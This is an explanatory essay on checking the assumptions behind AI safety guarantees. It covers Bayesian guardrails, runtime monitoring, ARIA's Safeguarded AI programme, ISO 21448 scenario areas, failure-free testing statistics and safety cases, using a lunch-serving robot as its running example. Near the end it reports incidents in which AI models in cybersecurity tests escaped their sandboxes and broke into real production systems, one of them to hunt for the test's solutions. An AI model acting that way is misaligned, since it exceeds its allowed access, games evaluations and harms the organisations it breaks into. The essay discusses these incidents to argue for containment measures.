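They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs only one way to work, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every way of causing harm, including unplanned harms such as serving grapefruit to the grandfather.

Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, and outsiders can then challenge the assumptions the designers wrote down, though they still have to find the missing ones themselves.

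### A bound over many theories

An agent can also avoid relying on a single world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action against many theories and blocks it if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm. The guardrail resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but it only accepts or rejects actions that another system proposes.

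The guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose the robot proposes a lunch and has three theories about it:

| Theory | Probability | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food is harmless | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 |
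| The food may be slightly off | 0.08 | 0.08/0.98, about 0.082 | 0.02 |
| The food reacts with the medicine | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and puts the risk at no more than 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.004$, it keeps all three, and the bound rises to 0.6. Averaging over the theories would give about 0.015. If the family accepts a 5% risk, only the guardrail with $\alpha = 0.004$ blocks the lunch.

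Bengio and colleagues prove that the true risk stays below the bound at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

where the last term is the true theory's prior probability. If that is 0.1 and the designer wants 95% reliability, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero and no $\alpha$ is small enough.

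With independent data, the agent would then settle on the closest listed theory, as in the coin example. That theory may predict nearly every lunch correctly and still be wrong about grapefruit, so the real risk can be higher than the risk it predicts. Bengio and colleagues say that finding bounds that need only partial theories is an open problem. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe only part of the world, have a similar purpose.

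They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine that explodes when a reward is too high. The true theory was always among 1,024 equally likely ones, so 95% reliability requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 actions is about 93%.

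### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong. If the monitor finds any, a backup controller takes over, because just switching the system off could be dangerous, for example if it were driving a car. The backup has fewer safety requirements to meet and relies on weaker assumptions.

Krentsel and colleagues propose monitoring each important assumption that the system can observe, since an assumption may fail before any harm occurs. In an example from *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), safety at a pedestrian crossing depends on the car detecting the crossing and braking, and on the assumption that the crossing is visible. A car that measures visibility can slow down in fog before it misses a crossing. Similarly, the lunch robot can compare the number of people at the table with its list.

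People don't write monitors for assumptions they haven't noticed, so Krentsel and colleagues advise adding measurements that don't come from the same requirements and model. The novelty detectors described earlier can also help, although they miss many unfamiliar inputs.

### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024, through a programme that Dalrymple initially directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

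ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had stopped the programme's machine-learning part. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, moves the £18 million for that part into tools for modelling and proof, and states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

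The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is offering to fund teams that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack the results. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Robots in human environments appear only among the possible applications.

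Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on reviewing the specifications and assumptions. Making proofs easier to produce would therefore narrow the evaluation gap much more than the other two gaps.

### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Car makers can't list every situation a car will meet, so they need a way to argue about the ones they have missed. The main standard for this is ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance isn't good enough, even if no part has broken. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

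| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | area 1 | area 2 |
| Unknown | area 4 | area 3 |

Engineers try to move scenarios out of area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates simulated layouts with features such as clutter and narrow passages. If a layout makes the vehicle's navigation software violate a safety limit, engineers have found an area 3 scenario, which now belongs in area 2. It moves to area 1 once they have reduced its risk to an acceptable level. This search can find new combinations of what the simulator represents, but it can't find a skid on ice if the simulator doesn't include ice.

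A manufacturer can therefore never prove that Area 3 is empty, and the standard doesn't require it to. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the manufacturer has to set a limit for the remaining risk and show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios stays within it. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor cars on the road, which includes checking whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

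The Tempe crash belongs in area 2 because Uber already knew that people cross away from crosswalks. A wider search for unknown scenarios would therefore not have fixed the problem. The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, so a safety argument has to cover those separately.

### What failure-free testing shows

To put a number on the remaining risk, engineers often count hours without a failure. Suppose a robot fails with the same probability $p$ in each hour, independently of other hours. The chance of $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

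$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the robot fails less than once per million hours, its maker needs about three million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and a thousand robots would take 125 days. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles without intervention would show that a car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

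The bound applies only to the conditions in the tests. Suppose the lunch robot always fails when a food reacts with someone's medicine, which happens in one of every 100,000 lunches in ordinary homes. It will probably get through 10,000 test lunches in those homes without a failure, giving a bound of 0.03%. This is correct for ordinary homes, where the true rate is 0.001%. If the maker then sells the same robot to care homes, where one lunch in 100 has such a reaction, the failure rate is 1%, about 33 times the bound.

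Repeated tests in the same place also provide less evidence than the same number of tests in different places. If the 10,000 lunches took place in 100 homes, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the home, the maker has 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%. Someone also has to recognise each failure. If the grandfather becomes dizzy the next morning and nobody connects it with lunch, the maker will record the lunch as a success.

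### Safety cases and unlisted hazards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that it state the approved uses, the assumptions, who is responsible for them and what would invalidate the argument. A safety case can't include a specific remedy for a hazard nobody has listed, but it can include limits on how much damage any failure could do.

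Two incidents that Krentsel and colleagues describe show why such limits matter. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. It exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered other organisations' real systems. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

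In both incidents, the evaluators had assumed isolation without adequately checking it. According to Krentsel and colleagues, blocking outgoing connections and access to production credentials would have contained both, so the evaluators didn't need to foresee the particular flaw or misconfiguration. Testing would have been less reliable, because at a rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain none about 81% of the time.

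### Questions for a reviewer

For each part of the model that the designers treat as complete, a reviewer should ask who vouches for it, what would reveal that it is wrong, and what happens then. Acceptable answers for the lunch robot might look like this:

| Assumption | Who vouches for it | What would reveal its failure | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The allergy records are complete | the clinician who last reviewed them | asking about a random sample of blanks | the robot asks about every blank until a new review |
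| Everyone at the table is on the list | an adult in the household, at each meal | more people than names | the robot asks about the newcomer before serving |
| The food rules cover the grandfather's medicine | his pharmacist | a new prescription, or symptoms after meals | the robot serves only meals the pharmacist has approved, and the family calls a doctor if he has symptoms |
| The test homes resemble this one | the manufacturer | people correct the robot more often than in the tests | the manufacturer restricts what the robot may do alone and tests it again |

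Whoever vouches for an assumption must be able to know whether it is true. A programmer can vouch for the code that reads the allergy records, but not for the accuracy of the records. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes a similar division for software that AI agents write, in which people approve the requirements and evidence from the running system corrects the model of the system's environment.

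If nobody would notice a failure until someone fell ill, the reviewer should ask for a limit that applies from the start, such as a menu that the pharmacist has approved. The response to a failure also mustn't depend on the assumption that failed.

The reviewer should ask the same questions about the list of assumptions. Someone who didn't write the list should look for missing entries, and the developers should investigate any mishap that doesn't fit an existing entry. Until they understand the mishap, the robot should prepare only meals that a person has checked.
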